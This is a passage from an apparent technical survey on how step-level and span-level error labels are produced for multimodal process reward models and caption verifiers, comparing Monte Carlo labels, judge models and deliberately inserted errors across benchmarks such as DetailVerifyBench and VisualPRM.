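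| Source of the problems | VisualPRM, 2025 | Standard scorer, 2026 | BayesianPRM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 58.5 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| MathVision | 62.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| MathVerse | 61.0 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| DynaMath | 62.7 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| WeMath | 61.8 | 63.1 | 64.1 |

So scorers of this size trained on this kind of data have hardly improved in a year and a half. Differences of a point or two may also come from the choice of cutoff above which a step counts as correct. Qiao and colleagues used 0.8 for every scorer, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the source of one of the other scorers, uses the cutoff that gives each model its best score. Higher scores are possible, since VRPRM, built on a newer model, reached 69.2.

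Errors in reading an image may be harder to judge than errors in reasoning about it. In DetailVerifyBench, other models had to mark the false words in captions written by Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 12% of the false words and had an F1 of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among models from other companies, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored highest, at 0.13, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.07. Since these models also scored low, the errors that remain in a strong model's captions may be hard for every current model to detect, not just for one that shares the captioning model's weaknesses. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

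Annotators can still find these errors by zooming in, taking their time and checking each other's work, as they did for DetailVerifyBench, where a batch of captions had to pass a check at 97% before the team accepted it. A judge model that can crop and enlarge parts of the image might come closer to matching the annotators.

### When a wrong step gets a good label

Monte Carlo labels don't need a judge, since they depend only on how often sampled continuations reach the right answer, but a continuation can reach it despite a wrong step. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution correctly writes the difference as $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$, then claims that 133 is 13 × 10 and sets $x+y=13$ and $x-y=10$. A weak model continues from there and gets a wrong answer with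 fractions. A strong model's continuation finds that $x$ would not be an integer, tries 19 × 7 instead and reaches the correct answer, 205, so the false factorisation gets credit for a success.

Guessing has the same effect on multiple-choice questions. The opposite mistake occurs when a step is right but the model is too weak to finish the problem. Suppose a solution reads an angle correctly, but the model completes the remaining trigonometry only 5% of the time. There is a $0.95^{16}$, or 44%, chance that all 16 continuations fail and VisualPRM's rule labels the correct reading as wrong. If a different solution misreads the angle and the model recovers 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the misreading is labeled as right. Sampling more continuations wouldn't distinguish these two steps, because they have the same success rate. With 64 continuations,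 each would be labeled as right 96% of the time.

Two findings about these labels seem to conflict. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in them mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that they deviate substantially from human labels regardless of the model's ability or how many continuations it writes. Both findings may hold because a stronger model reaches the right answer more often from flawed partial solutions as well as from correct ones.

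The Athena team compared models' step labels with human labels on 50 text-only mathematics problems. Labels from a seven-billion-parameter model were right 78.2% of the time, and labels from a 72-billion-parameter model 83.4%. Where the two models gave the same label, it was right 94.1% of the time. This is close to the 94.7% expected if their mistakes were independent, so the two models seem to make mistakes on largely different steps. The method discards steps where the models disagree, which would be about 31% of steps under the same assumption.

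With this filter, about 5,000 labelled solutions were enough to train a scorer that beat the previous best on VisualProcessBench by 3.9 points. Producing the data took 1/45 of the computing time that 300,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples needed. For images, however, both models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family. If they misread the same details in a diagram, their mistakes are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct.

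Judges and Monte Carlo labels also disagree. In VL-PRM300K, o4-mini's labels differed from the Monte Carlo labels on most incorrect solutions. Ong and colleagues tried counting a step as right only if half, or even 90%, of its continuations succeeded, but scorers trained on o4-mini's labels still did better overall than those trained on the Monte Carlo labels. This result favours o4-mini's labels but doesn't show how often they were right.

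BayesianPRM addresses a related problem, which arises when one model writes the continuations and a weaker one later uses the scorer. Let $r$ be the scorer's prediction for a partial solution, and let $q_{\text{strong}}$ and $q_{\text{weak}}$ be the two models' chances of completing it correctly. The error for the weak model is then

$$r - q_{\text{weak}} = (r - q_{\text{strong}}) + (q_{\text{strong}} - q_{\text{weak}})$$

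If the strong model succeeds 75% of the time and the weak model succeeds 25% of the time, a scorer that predicts 0.80 is 0.55 too high for the weak model. Only 0.05 of this is the scorer's own error.

BayesianPRM makes 20 predictions for each step. A small network gives more weight to predictions with higher estimated reliability, based on held-out labels. The method then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, where $r_m$ is the prediction, so lower predictions count more. For two equally reliable predictions of 0.9 and 0.8, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the final score is 0.81 instead of their average, 0.85.

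On four benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.257 with a standard scorer and 0.186 with BayesianPRM. When the scorers chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 55.0% with the standard scorer and 56.5% with BayesianPRM, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. But BayesianPRM still predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, so even a perfectly calibrated score is high for a false step if the model reliably recovers from it.

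### Errors made to order

Developers can insert errors themselves instead of looking for them, so they know where each error is and what the text should say. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite one step of a correct solution for this reason, noting that a model's own failures may contain several interacting errors. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) inserts an error but keeps the final answer correct, so a judge can't detect the error by checking the answer.

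An inserted error may be easier to find than a real one. To prevent this, DetailVerifyBench used Gemini 3 Flash to change facts in the corrected captions and GPT-5.2 to look for the changes without seeing the image. Any change that GPT-5.2 found was removed, and Gemini tried again with feedback on what had revealed the change. Detecting the errors that survived two rounds should require the image.

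Most models still found them far more easily than real errors.

| Judge | F1 on real errors | F1 on inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

False alarms could explain some of this gap, because they lower the score more when errors are rare, and 37% of the real captions contain no error. But false alarms don't affect the share of false words found, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12% of them in the real captions, compared with 66% of the inserted ones. A likelier explanation is that inserted errors are easier to see, because they usually change details that Gemini 3 Pro had read correctly, whereas real errors are in details that a strong model misread.

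Inserted errors also differ from real ones in type. The real captions contained eight errors about the scene and one about the camera, while the captions with inserted errors contained 86 and 92. Inserted errors can still help compare judges, since models rank roughly the same on both sets. But they are a poor guide to how many real errors a judge will catch, and a scorer trained only on them may learn to detect the wrong types of error.

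People can write the errors instead. For SHEEP, writers invented 400 false answers, which the team translated to make 1,600. Mickus and colleagues found that these resembled model-written errors in their overall distribution and gave a reasonable picture of how well detectors work. Annotators also agreed more on them than on the models' own responses. This agreement isn't evidence that the errors are realistic, because the writers had to include one type of error per answer, and a deliberate mistake is probably more clear-cut than an accidental one.

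### What better models change

Better models are making labels cheaper. *When Models Lie, We Learn* used GPT-4o to label the spans in its text-only dataset for $535, and roughly estimates that RAGTruth's human labels cost $3,000. But GPT-4o could compare each answer with a correct reference text, whereas a model judging an answer about a photograph has to work out the facts itself. Stronger models are getting better at this. When a step's label depends on whether a model can finish the problem, stronger models also mislabel correct steps as bad less often.

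Even with stronger models, people have to choose conventions for where a span ends and whether a valid deduction from a misreading counts as wrong. What a report should mention also depends on its purpose, which the model must be given. Monte Carlo labels may even get worse in one respect, since a stronger model recovers from more false steps. And when the model in training is among the best, there may be no judge model that reads images more accurately, so people still have to look closely at the image to find the remaining misreadings.
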